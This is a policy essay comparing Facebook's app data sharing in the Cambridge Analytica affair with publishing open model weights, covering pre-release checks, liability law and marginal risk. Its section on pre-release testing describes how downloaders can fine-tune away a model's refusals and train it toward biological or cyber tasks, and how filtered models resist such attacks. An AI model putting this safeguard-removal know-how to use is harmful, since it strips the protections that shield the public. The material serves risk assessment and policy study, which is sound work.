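The number of holders matters a great deal here. Suppose that n people hold copies and that each, when asked, deletes every copy with probability q. If they decide independently, the probability that no copy survives is

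qⁿ.

Five parties gave Facebook assurances about Kogan's data. If each had been 99% reliable, the chance of complete deletion would have been about 95%. With a thousand equally reliable holders, it would be about one in 23,000. These figures are only an illustration, because real holders are not independent and differ greatly in honesty. A single holder who doesn't intend to delete anything brings the probability to zero in either case. But a developer that has published weights must expect many more holders than Facebook had, and cannot ask most of them to delete their copies.

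This conclusion about recall follows from the number of copies and the ease of making more, so it would hold even if Facebook had behaved perfectly. The Facebook case is mainly useful for showing how hard it is to check that data has been deleted, even with a short list of suspects.

Even if Facebook failed because it neglected its controls, diligence would achieve less for a developer of open weights, which lacks those controls. The developer can search for mirrored copies, warn the public, ask hosting companies to drop a customer and release a better version. These steps mostly affect people who want to stay on good terms with the developer.

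Less control does not by itself mean more harm. A developer of open weights publishes one set of weights and can study it for as long as it likes before release. Facebook lacked this advantage because it was sending new data every day to thousands of apps, each with its own purpose, and would have had to keep watching all of them.

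## Checks before access and before release

A company that cannot take back what it shares has its best chance of preventing misuse before sharing it. Facebook could examine each app before sending it data. A developer of open weights will never hear from most of the people who download its model, so it has to examine the model before release instead.

### What Facebook checked under version 1

The Platform Policy required every app to have a privacy policy telling users what data it would use and how it would share them. Rennie records that Facebook admitted checking only whether the link to the privacy policy worked, which it did with automated tools.

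A person reading the privacy policy of Kogan's app might have caught the app, because some of the policy's terms conflicted with Facebook's rules. They would probably not have discovered the plan to target political adverts, which the policy did not mention, according to the Canadian privacy commissioner.

Facebook argued in court that reviewing every app's policy was practically impossible. It also argued that the commissioner's 2014 guidance was for platforms to link to such policies, which Facebook did. The first argument is sound if Facebook had to read everything. At ten minutes each, the policies of all 41 million apps would have taken about 6.8 million hours to read, or a year's work for about 3,800 people. But Facebook could have started with the roughly 13,000 apps that were requesting friend data every day. At the same speed, one person could have read their policies in about fourteen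 months.

In 2013, by Facebook's figures, 46% of developers had not looked at the Platform Policy or the terms of service since launching their apps. They had accepted the rules at the start, so the figure mainly shows that nearly half had not kept up with changes. The first Canadian judge to hear the case called the figure insignificant, but Rennie considered it useful evidence.

For several months in 2009, developers could pay Facebook $375 for a "Verified App" badge, which suggested that their app had passed a stricter check. In a case that Facebook settled in 2012, the FTC alleged that Facebook had given the badge to 254 apps without examining their security any more closely than that of other apps.

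### Six million enforcement actions

Facebook did so little checking before granting access that it depended on catching violations later. It took about 6 million enforcement actions against apps between August 2012 and July 2018, according to Rennie, which is roughly 2,700 a day.

The total sounds impressive but reveals very little, because the reasons for the actions are unknown. An action against a game that sent too many invitations may count the same as one against an app that sold people's data. Nor does a large total show that Facebook caught most violations. Suppose that apps committed V violations, that Facebook caught a share d of them, and that it took one action for each one caught. The number of actions is then

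d × V.

The 6 million violations Facebook caught could have been 95% of about 6.3 million, or 5% of 120 million. To find out which was closer to the truth, Facebook would have had to audit a random sample of apps and count the violations it had missed.

The ban on Kogan's app in December 2015 is presumably one of the 6 million. It looks like a success in the statistics, although Kogan had already delivered the data. The U.S. Department of Justice also alleged that Facebook considered a developer's financial value when deciding how quickly and severely to punish a violation. If so, even a complete list of violations would not predict how Facebook responded to them.

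### App Review and the refused request

App Review, introduced with version 2, was a much better check because developers had to show how any extra data would improve their users' experience. A reviewer could compare the data requested with what the app did. The developer of a travel app could explain why it needed people's past locations, but a personality quiz that scored Ruth on her own answers had no obvious need for Tom's birthday.

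Kogan's app failed this test in May 2014. Facebook refused his request before he signed his contract with SCL Elections, which makes the refusal the best evidence in the affair that a check before access can work. But the refusal applied only under the new rules. Facebook did not examine the app and let it keep collecting friend data under the old rules during the grace period.

App Review would not have stopped every dishonest developer. Reviewers could see what an app did with data on the screen, but not what happened to the data on the developer's servers. The maker of a useful travel app could have passed review honestly and sold a copy of the data a year later.

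Version 2 protected Tom mainly by making friend data unavailable to most apps, so reviewers did not have to guess whether those apps' developers could be trusted with it.

### Testing what an attacker could make

A developer of open weights can find out what the worst users might achieve, even though it cannot ask each user to justify their access. Testing only the finished model is not enough, because anyone who downloads it can change it. A thorough risk assessment before release goes roughly as follows.

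1. The developer decides which harms would rule out a release, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each before it sees any results.
2. It tests the model in the form it intends to publish.
3. It trains away the model's refusals, as a downloader could.
4. It trains this altered model to be as good as possible at the dangerous task, and gives it useful tools such as a web browser.
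5. It compares the results with the thresholds and with what people can already do using other models.
6. It asks outside experts to criticise the method, and then publishes the weights, delays them, changes the model or keeps it closed.

OpenAI followed most of these steps before it released gpt-oss, two open-weight models, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), and call the third and fourth steps malicious fine-tuning. They used the larger model, which has about 117 billion weights. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while they trained it on those tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately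 vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

The altered model did worse in both fields than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below "High" risk under its own safety rules. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Unlike App Review, this kind of test does not rely on people being honest about their plans, but it does require testers who are at least as good as future attackers. OpenAI's staff had expertise and computing power that few criminals can match, so the result is fairly reassuring about attacks that were possible in 2025. They could not test methods that nobody had invented yet. They also tested only two fields, which left out harms such as fraud, where a much weaker model can write a convincing letter. OpenAI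 was also judging a product it wanted to release, although outside experts reviewed its method.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to stop refusing is easy because the weights still contain the knowledge needed to answer. A developer can try to keep the model from ever learning dangerous material by removing it from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

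Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material that might help someone create a biological threat. To filter the text, they used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small language model to select which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

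The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still substantially resisted the attack after 10,000 training steps (adjustments to the weights) on 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few dozen steps, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards of that kind.

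But the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone included it in the prompt. A person who connects such a model to a search engine can restore some of the lost ability without changing the weights. The experiment also doesn't show whether filtering works as well in large models such as Muse Spark Open, which has 118 times as many weights as the models in the study. Large models may be better at inferring what their training text left out.

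Filtering training text suits some dangers better than others. Few chatbot users need detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, so a developer can leave it out. A developer cannot filter out persuasive writing or knowledge of software faults in the same way, because honest users need them too. Filtering is still the nearest equivalent to Facebook's decision to stop offering friend data, because it protects people without requiring the developer to know who is using the model. OpenAI filtered some hazardous chemical, biological and nuclear material from gpt-oss's training text and also tested the finished model.

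### Releasing in stages

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer that is still unsure can postpone it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases it looked for misuse, and by November it had found no strong evidence of it. But the delay gave OpenAI less control than it had planned, because two outside researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replication of the full-size model in August.

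Meta staged its release of Muse Spark 1.2 differently, running it as a closed model before publishing the weights. Customers used the closed version inside Meta's guardrails, so Meta could learn how people misused the model with them in place, but not what people would do without them. Meta had also announced in August that it would publish the weights, so anyone seriously planning misuse had a reason to wait.

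The main advantage of staged release is that the developer can stop before the last stage. Meta has not committed to opening every model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed.

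### Meta's release rules

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set rules for developing and releasing models, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophic scenario if it could not reduce the danger. It also promised not to release a model that gave significant help towards such a scenario. The word "uniquely" makes the first, stricter rule depend on marginal risk, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack that people could already carry out without it.

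For Muse Spark Open, Meta applied a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta reported in October 2026 that it had evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. It also reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured".

Strong safeguards are less reassuring in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because users can remove them through further training. Meta's announcement does not mention testing the model after malicious fine-tuning. Meta put detailed results in the model's description and promised a full evaluation report soon. Outside researchers who find a mistake in that report can influence Meta's next release, but they will be too late to influence this one.

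The licence preserves one check before access. According to Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, a company selling Muse Spark Open as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. This lets Meta examine the largest sellers, but the size of the threshold suggests a commercial purpose, and the requirement does not cover private downloads.

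### What Meta's board can block

Zuckerberg promised another check on model releases in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an open letter dated 10 August 2026. He wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta would therefore give its independent board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, describes this body as a new independent committee of the board.

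On this wording, the directors can refuse to approve a set of criteria, but their power over a particular model is much less clear. Zuckerberg did not write that they could veto a release, that they had to finish their review before Meta published the weights, or that finding a failure would have any consequences. A review after publication could still embarrass the company and improve its next decision, but it could not protect anyone from a model whose weights were already public.

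The board's independence also has limits. Heath points out that Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes, which effectively let him determine who sits on the board. Heath still thinks the committee is a meaningful internal check, but that the real test will be whether it can stop a release when commercial pressure is greatest. Zuckerberg acknowledged in the letter that Meta is founder-controlled, but said the chief executives of all the leading AI companies have extensive authority over releases. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that other companies have the same weakness.

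There is little evidence yet of how the directors use their new power. Meta released Muse Glimmer on the day of the letter, while it was still setting up the arrangement. Its October announcement of Muse Spark Open mentions the framework but not the board, so it is unclear whether the directors had any part in the decision.

The August arrangement is a promise that Meta can change, and it is weaker than what Facebook had to accept in its 2019 settlement with the FTC. Under that settlement, a government order required the board to have an independent privacy committee, and only a supermajority of the directors could remove its members.

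### Checks from outside the company

*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer not submitting its models for federal review. In his August letter, Zuckerberg proposed instead that leading developers give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, along with engineers to help repair vulnerable systems. Officials could then examine the models early without delaying their release, which mattered to Zuckerberg because he thought even a month's delay could endanger America's lead.

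Early access makes particular sense for open weights because officials can still affect the decision to publish them. But an unfinished model may lack abilities that the final one has, so testing it cannot replace testing the weights the developer will publish.

ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that in mid-September Zuckerberg was still saying each company must make sure its own technology is safe. Two weeks later, after a lunch with President Trump and the heads of other technology companies, he announced shared commitments. According to B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026), the companies would assess risks internally, accept external audits and have their boards review the auditors' reports. Outside auditors could correct the weakness of a company assessing its own work. For open weights, though, the auditors would have to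 report before the release and have the right to test altered versions of the model as well as the official one.

### One decision for every later use

Facebook had to make millions of decisions and was bound to get some wrong, but it could correct them. If it approved a bad app, it could cut the app off a few days later and look for similar ones.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, that single decision gives access to both the law firm and the fraudster, including for uses that people discover later. In his letter, Zuckerberg argued that there are few precedents for judging the risk from biological and chemical weapons, and that if harmful cases begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta can do that for its next model, or for a closed one, but not for weights that people already have.

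There is good evidence that old weights can gain new abilities. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys improvements made after a model's main training, such as giving it tools or better instructions, and estimates how much additional training each was worth. Most raised performance on a relevant test as much as a more than fivefold increase in the computing power used for training would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

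Defenders improve as well. Zuckerberg argues that when everyone has capable models, people will find and repair software faults faster than attackers can exploit them, and that the defenders will have more computing power. By the time somebody has trained a 2026 model to do something new, banks and hospitals may be using much stronger models to protect themselves. This is plausible for cybersecurity, where a repair can reach millions of computers in a day, but less so for biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to test and distribute than a software update. Zuckerberg's proposals for biology include tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of new treatments, which would reduce the danger whether or not Meta published its weights. But other people would have to carry them out, and Meta cannot assume when it releases a model that they will.

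A developer can allow for later improvements by requiring a wide safety margin. It can check that the model is below the danger threshold today and that a similar model trained with five or twenty times the computing power would be too. The survey's figures are only a rough guide, since they come from ordinary tests and from techniques known in 2023. A model that passes only the first check may still be safe to offer through a server, where the developer can withdraw it if the margin disappears.

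## Who answers for downstream use

When a company's checks fail, someone it never meant to help can harm people who have no dealings with it. Kogan is to blame for selling Facebook users' data, and a fraudster who writes letters with Glimmer is to blame for the fraud. The company's responsibility for supplying the data or the weights is harder to settle. Courts have debated it for years in Facebook's case, most thoroughly in Canada. There are new statutes on model weights but hardly any rulings.

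### The Canadian case

The Canadian privacy commissioner concluded in 2019 that Facebook had broken the country's privacy law for businesses, and in February 2020 asked the Federal Court to enforce that finding. The dispute was over whether Facebook had met its duties to get people's meaningful consent before disclosing their information and to protect that information with safeguards that suit its sensitivity.

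Facebook won the first ruling, in April 2023. The judge, Manson, found himself in an "evidentiary vacuum". The commissioner had not used the power to compel evidence from Facebook, and had called no experts on what Facebook could have done differently and no users to describe what they expected. On safeguards, Manson accepted that Facebook's duty ended once it had disclosed the information to an app. He reasoned that the law protects information a company controls, and that it applies equally to a car dealership and a social media giant. Even if the duty continued, he found too little evidence that Facebook's contracts with developers were inadequate.

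This view of the duty has practical appeal. A dealership that sends a customer's address to an insurer with the customer's consent cannot realistically inspect the insurer's computers for years afterwards.

Three appeal judges unanimously reversed the decision in September 2024. Manson had not considered the people who installed the app separately from their friends, and Rennie, writing for the appeal court, thought the difference was fundamental. Tom never saw the privacy policy of Kogan's app. By joining Facebook he had in effect agreed to "an unknown disclosure, to an unknown app, at an unknown time".

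Rennie found Ruth's consent inadequate too, although it was a closer question because she had seen a permission screen. Facebook's terms and data policy together ran to about 13,600 words, and Zuckerberg had told US senators that most people probably did not read them in full. A reasonable person who installed a personality quiz would not have understood that its maker might sell the data for political targeting. Judges apply the "reasonable person" standard themselves, so the court did not need users to testify.

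Rennie partly agreed with Facebook's argument on safeguards. The duty covers a company's internal handling of data, so what Facebook did after the disclosure was not legally relevant in itself. Facebook had already breached the duty by never reading the apps' privacy policies and by letting Kogan's app keep collecting data after he asked for data the app did not need, a request Facebook's own witness called a "red flag". Its failure to warn users or ban Kogan in 2015 mattered only as evidence of how little care it had taken beforehand.

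Rennie replied that if Facebook could not read every policy, it had created that problem itself by inviting the apps in. He loosely, by his own description, compared Facebook to a bar that invites customers for profit and then complains that too many came and some behaved badly. Facebook could rely on developers to honour their contracts "only to a point", since it makes no sense to expect good faith from a bad actor.

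Rennie also rejected Facebook's defence that the commissioner had approved its system in 2010. The commissioner had encouraged Facebook to keep improving when giving that approval, and the court did not have to defer to the old opinion. But Rennie understood why Facebook had raised the point, and he warned officials against making categorical statements about technology that is still changing.

The appeal court declared that Facebook had broken the law but imposed no fine. It left open whether to order changes, since Facebook said it had already made them. The declaration is on hold. According to the docket for the Supreme Court of Canada's *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, the appeal court suspended its order in December 2024, and nine Supreme Court judges heard Facebook's appeal on 19 March 2026 and reserved judgment. They had not ruled by early September, and no ruling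 appears to have followed.

According to the law firm Bennett Jones, in *Privacy Goes to the Top Court* (Promislow, Poirier and colleagues, 2026), the judges must decide whether Facebook obtained meaningful consent and whether it had adequate safeguards for information "in its possession or custody". That wording suits Rennie's focus on the period before disclosure. Swift (2026), in *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court*, reported that Facebook's lawyer was often on the defensive. CIPPIC (2026), a legal clinic that intervened to argue for a strong reading of privacy rights, thought the judges seemed receptive, but neither impression reliably predicts the result.

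The ruling will matter to the comparison with weights. If the judges restore Manson's decision, a company's duty to safeguard data will end when it hands the data over, but if they uphold Rennie's, the company will have to answer for how carefully it decided to do so.

### A duty to keep watching

The FTC went further in the settlement it announced in July 2019, which imposed a $5 billion penalty and gave Facebook duties that continue after an app has received data. Every year, each developer covered by the order must certify that it follows the Platform's terms and explain why it needs each kind of data. Facebook must cut off developers that do not certify, and must check the others through reviews, automated scans and yearly tests or audits. It must base any punishment only on factors such as the severity of the violation, the developer's record and the law. This rule addresses the allegation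 that Facebook had been more lenient with developers who were worth more to it.

These duties bind only Facebook. The FTC could impose them because it accused Facebook of breaking its 2012 order, and Facebook agreed to them without admitting wrongdoing.

The order's requirements depend on Facebook's power to refuse a developer's next request for data. Meta could ask everyone who downloads Glimmer to certify once a year that they use it lawfully, but a person who ignored the request would lose nothing. Similar requirements would be easier to apply to a closed model, because its developer can suspend a customer's account.

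### The New Mexico verdict

In October 2026 a New Mexico state judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026), the suit grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair, and the sharing of data with apps was an important part of it. The suit also covered hate speech and misinformation, so the penalty was not only for sharing friends' data.

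The jury had decided in September that Meta made 26 wilfully false statements. According to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*, some concerned its investigation of outside app developers after the scandal. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that, according to Mathew's order, Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data but notified them about only two apps out of thousands. Apps linked to misuse had reached the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans.

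The jury counted about 43.9 million violations, and state law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each, or nearly $219.5 billion in total. Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, about $570 per violation. In August, Meta had settled Cambridge Analytica claims by 46 other states and two territories for $459 million. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, found the terms inside a $17 billion agreement about harm to children. New Mexico's award is about 54 times the amount those 48 governments will share.

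New Mexico may never collect that much. Meta says it will appeal, which the state's attorney general expects to take three or four years, while interest adds 15% a year. Meta's lawyers argue that the fine is unconstitutionally large and that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that legal experts think Meta has a strong basis for seeking a reduction. Mathew has yet to decide whether to appoint an independent monitor, as the state wants.

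The verdict punishes Meta for what it told people, not for letting Kogan take the data. If Facebook had described its data sharing truthfully, the same sharing might not have broken this law. A developer of open weights could face a similar claim if it lied about how safe its model was, but warning that people can remove the safeguards would be a good defence.

### What the law requires of open-weight developers

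The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act treats some open models more leniently.

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
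| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations is

6 × N × D,

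where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The file name of Unsloth's copy of Muse Spark Open indicates that the model uses only 42 billion of its weights at a time. It would therefore cross the European threshold at about 40 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for one of its Llama 4 models, and later training adds to the total.

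The lighter duties also depend on the licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for some uses. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence should qualify, but Muse Spark Open's probably does not, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Meta.

Some of the Act's provisions fit published weights badly. The Commission can demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model, but a developer can delete only its own copies. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new developer, with duties of their own, mainly when the change takes more than a third as much computing power as the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Companies that sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to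 sign, promise to protect a model's weights until they publish or delete them. This duty therefore ends at disclosure, as Facebook said its own did.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, so Muse Spark Open would need about 400 trillion tokens to be covered on its training text alone. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, allows 72 hours. But a developer that cannot see how people use its weights may discover very few incidents, and ordinary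 fraud falls far below California's definition of a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for a breach of the California rules. The penalty can be up to $1 million, and none of it goes to victims of misuse.

Licences mostly protect the developer. Meta's Llama licences disclaim responsibility for what the model produces, and require users to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over their use. This makes the user pay instead of Meta, but only if Meta can find the user. The licence cannot take away a victim's right to sue, because the victim never accepted it.

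Under product liability law, a maker pays for injuries caused by a defective product. A revised European directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A student's model would usually be exempt, but a court might decide that Meta releases free models as part of its business. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, so someone who loses only money to a fraudster could not claim under it.

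In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. The company ran the chatbot on its own servers and could change it at any time. No American court appears to have decided a similar claim about model weights that someone downloaded and altered.

### What Facebook owed Tom

Suppose a fraudster runs Glimmer at home and uses it to write to Tom, pretending to be a nephew who needs money. Downstream use has now harmed Tom twice, but his legal position is quite different this time.

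Facebook had two duties to Tom before Kogan built an app, because it held information about him. It needed his consent to disclose that information, and it had to protect it. As the developer of Glimmer, Meta has no such relationship with Tom. He may never have heard of the model, and Meta could not have asked his permission, because nobody knew whom the fraudster would choose. Neither duty in the Canadian case therefore applies to Meta here.

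Privacy law can still apply to weights in another way, because European data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If Glimmer could output Tom's address, Tom might have a claim over that whether or not anyone had defrauded him.

For the fraud itself, Tom would have to argue that Meta was negligent, meaning that it owed him reasonable care and failed to take it. The cases about bars that Rennie mentioned show how a business can owe a duty of care to strangers. In 1995 the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that a bar can owe a duty to other people on the road when it serves a customer who may drive drunk. In 2006 it refused to place a similar duty on private party hosts, partly because a bar can monitor how much its customers drink and makes money from serving them. Meta has a commercial motive, as a bar does,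 but its ability to monitor is as limited as the private hosts' or more so.

Rennie's focus on carelessness before disclosure is the part of the Canadian ruling that does carry over. Someone could apply the same reasoning to Meta's decision to publish a model. But Facebook had received a specific warning about a specific app and could have cut it off, whereas Meta would know only that some people who download a model will misuse it.

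### Should responsibility follow control?

One simple principle is that whoever can prevent a harm should answer for it. Blaming a company for something it could not stop seems unfair, and fining it seems pointless if the fine cannot change anything. On this view, the fraudster answers for the letter to Tom, a hosting company answers if it ignores obvious misuse on its servers, and Meta answers only for models it runs itself. The new European directive partly follows this principle. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it still controls the product, for example through software updates. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability.

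A developer can choose how much control to keep, so a rule that makes it pay only for harm it could have controlled rewards it for giving up the means of prevention. Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse of a model would cause $10 million of harm if nobody monitored its use. A developer that keeps the model closed can spend $2 million on monitoring and reduce the harm to $1 million. Under this rule, it pays $3 million in total. If it publishes the weights instead, it pays nothing and the victims bear the full $10 million.

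Something similar happened with music. Napster, an early file-sharing service, kept an index of its users' songs on its own servers, and in 2001 an American appeals court held that it had to block pirated ones. Grokster and other successors distributed software that worked without a central index. The same appeals court ruled in their favour in 2004, largely because they could not see or stop what particular users copied. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in 2005, because there was strong evidence that the companies had promoted their software for piracy. Companies that encourage wrongdoing can therefore be liable even if they cannot see or stop it, but the ruling would not cover a developer that publishes a model for research and business.

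It makes more sense to hold a developer responsible for how it used the control it had before release, including its choice to give that control up. The day before Meta published Muse Spark Open, it could still have tested the model further, delayed it or kept it closed. Rennie had a similar view, that Facebook could not contract itself out of its duties because it had created the opportunity for the breach.

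Defenders of open weights can object that this goes too far if it makes developers pay for every later crime. A university that gives a model away has no revenue from it to pay damages, and nobody holds Linux's programmers liable for attacks that criminals launch from Linux computers. Because developers can do so little after release, unlimited liability would mostly discourage them from releasing anything.

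A duty of reasonable care before release avoids most of that problem. A developer would have to show that it tested what a determined person could do with the altered model, took the results seriously and described the risks honestly. If it had done so, it would not owe compensation for a crime it could not reasonably have foreseen. This gives developers a reason to take care before release, the one thing that can still help, but it leaves people like Tom with no one to sue when the developer was careful and nobody can find the fraudster.

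## Who is harmed, and what was available anyway

Tom was wronged as soon as Kogan's app collected his birthday and likes without asking him. Meta's release of Glimmer did not harm Tom until a fraudster used the model to write to him. Defenders of open weights rely on this difference. They also point out that only Facebook could supply friend data on such a scale, but a criminal who cannot get one model can often download another that is nearly as good.

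### Did the profiling work?

Someone who secretly reads a diary wrongs its owner even if the owner ends up no worse off, and taking Tom's data was a wrong of this kind. The scandal became famous because people feared a further harm, that Cambridge Analytica had used the data to change voters' choices.

In November 2018, Denham, the British information commissioner, wrote that "we may never know" whether campaigns had influenced people without their realising it, but that several organisations had certainly compromised people's privacy. The Society for Computers and Law quoted her in *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018).

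By October 2020 the ICO had used seized computers, emails and contracts to work out what Cambridge Analytica did with the data. The company's methods were mostly standard. Staff downloaded free software that data scientists commonly use, tried different kinds of model and looked for the ones that predicted best. The models had some success with the people whose data trained them, but the ICO thought their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". This is a common problem, because a model with hundreds of adjustable numbers can learn the quirks of one group instead of patterns that hold for everyone. If Kogan's personality model had the same problem, the effect would have been serious. At most 270,000 Americans had installed his app, less than 1% of the 30 million whose profiles Cambridge Analytica received, so nearly all the scores were guesses about people like Tom, who had not installed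 it.

Some of the firm's employees doubted the results and worried about what its leaders were telling the public. The firm claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million American adults, but the ICO thought this might be an exaggeration.

The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of the data in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not tell from the files which of Kogan's data, if any, went into a particular campaign. It found that the data could not have played a part in the Brexit referendum, because Kogan had supplied records of American voters. Byline Times (2020) reasonably objected to press coverage that treated this as clearing everyone involved, because the ICO's letter had a limited scope and well-informed critics had never alleged the link to the Leave campaigns that headlines reported as disproved. The ICO also examined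 computers rather than voters, so it could not have measured whether any advert changed anyone's mind.

The best-known evidence for personality targeting comes from three experiments that Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues published in 2017. They showed Facebook adverts to more than 3.5 million people, using the pages people liked as a guide to their personalities. Adverts that matched a person's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than adverts that did not. But the purchase figure comes from a beauty retailer's campaign that reached about 3.1 million people and sold to only about 390 of them. Dean Eckles and two colleagues pointed out that Facebook's software chooses who sees each advert, so the groups being compared may have differed in ways the researchers did not intend.

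Votes are probably harder to change than a choice of make-up. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. They did find effects in primaries, where voters cannot simply follow their party, and Cambridge Analytica worked for Cruz in a primary. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues found that tailoring political messages to the audience could work better than sending everyone the same message, mainly on one of the two policies they tested. Using more than one fact about each person brought no further gain, though Cambridge Analytica advertised that it had thousands.

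Kogan's data is therefore unlikely to have decided a presidential election, though it may have had small effects that nobody measured. Opponents of open weights can cite the affair as an example of a huge privacy breach, but not of a stolen election.

### Harm that depends on a user

Publishing a model's weights does not necessarily wrong anyone. A million people could download Glimmer and use it only to summarise documents. Others can also prepare in the time between publication and misuse, whereas Tom could do nothing to protect data that Kogan already had.

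However, a model can disclose personal data by itself. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in stages, and searched it for passages copied from the training text. They found about 600, including one with a real person's name, email address, phone number and postal address. Anyone who publishes weights containing such a passage discloses it to everyone who downloads them, leaving that person in much the same position as Tom was with Facebook. The developer of a closed model can at least stop an address from appearing in answers once somebody complains.

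Memorised data is a much smaller problem than the data Facebook shared about users' friends. GPT-2's training text came from public web pages, and the researchers had to sift the output to find the copied passages, whereas Facebook's platform was designed to send apps labelled records. The comparison would be closer if a developer trained an open-weight model on private material, such as its users' conversations.

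Critics of open weights can also reply that victims of misuse never agreed to anything either. Tom did not agree to receive the fraudulent letter, and people who find their faces in fake sexual images did not agree to that use. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted in a November update that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

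But the two kinds of harm still differ in whose act required consent. When a student makes a fake sexual image of a classmate, the student is the one who needed the classmate's consent. The model's developer supplied a tool, as a camera maker does, and nobody expects a camera maker to get consent from everyone its customers might photograph. Facebook needed Tom's consent because it held his data and passed it on itself.

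Model weights harm no one until someone misuses them, and this difference is reassuring only if misuse is unlikely. A developer that knows how people have misused earlier image generators can expect some people to misuse the next one in the same way. It can be nearly certain that there will be victims, even though it can't name them in advance.

### Marginal risk

Facebook needed Tom's consent for each disclosure of his data, however little privacy he had left. By 2014 thousands of apps were collecting friend data, and several other companies had probably obtained his birthday before Kogan's app requested it. A developer of open weights has a different duty to Tom, which is to avoid exposing him to unreasonable risk. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on what other models were available. If the fraudster would have written an equally good letter with another model, keeping Glimmer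 closed would not have helped Tom.

Marginal risk expresses this as a subtraction:

marginal risk = P(harm | release) − P(harm | no release).

The first term is the probability of the harm if the developer publishes the weights, and the second is its probability if the developer does not. If they are 5% and 4%, the release adds one percentage point. The difference can be negative, because a release may help defenders more than attackers.

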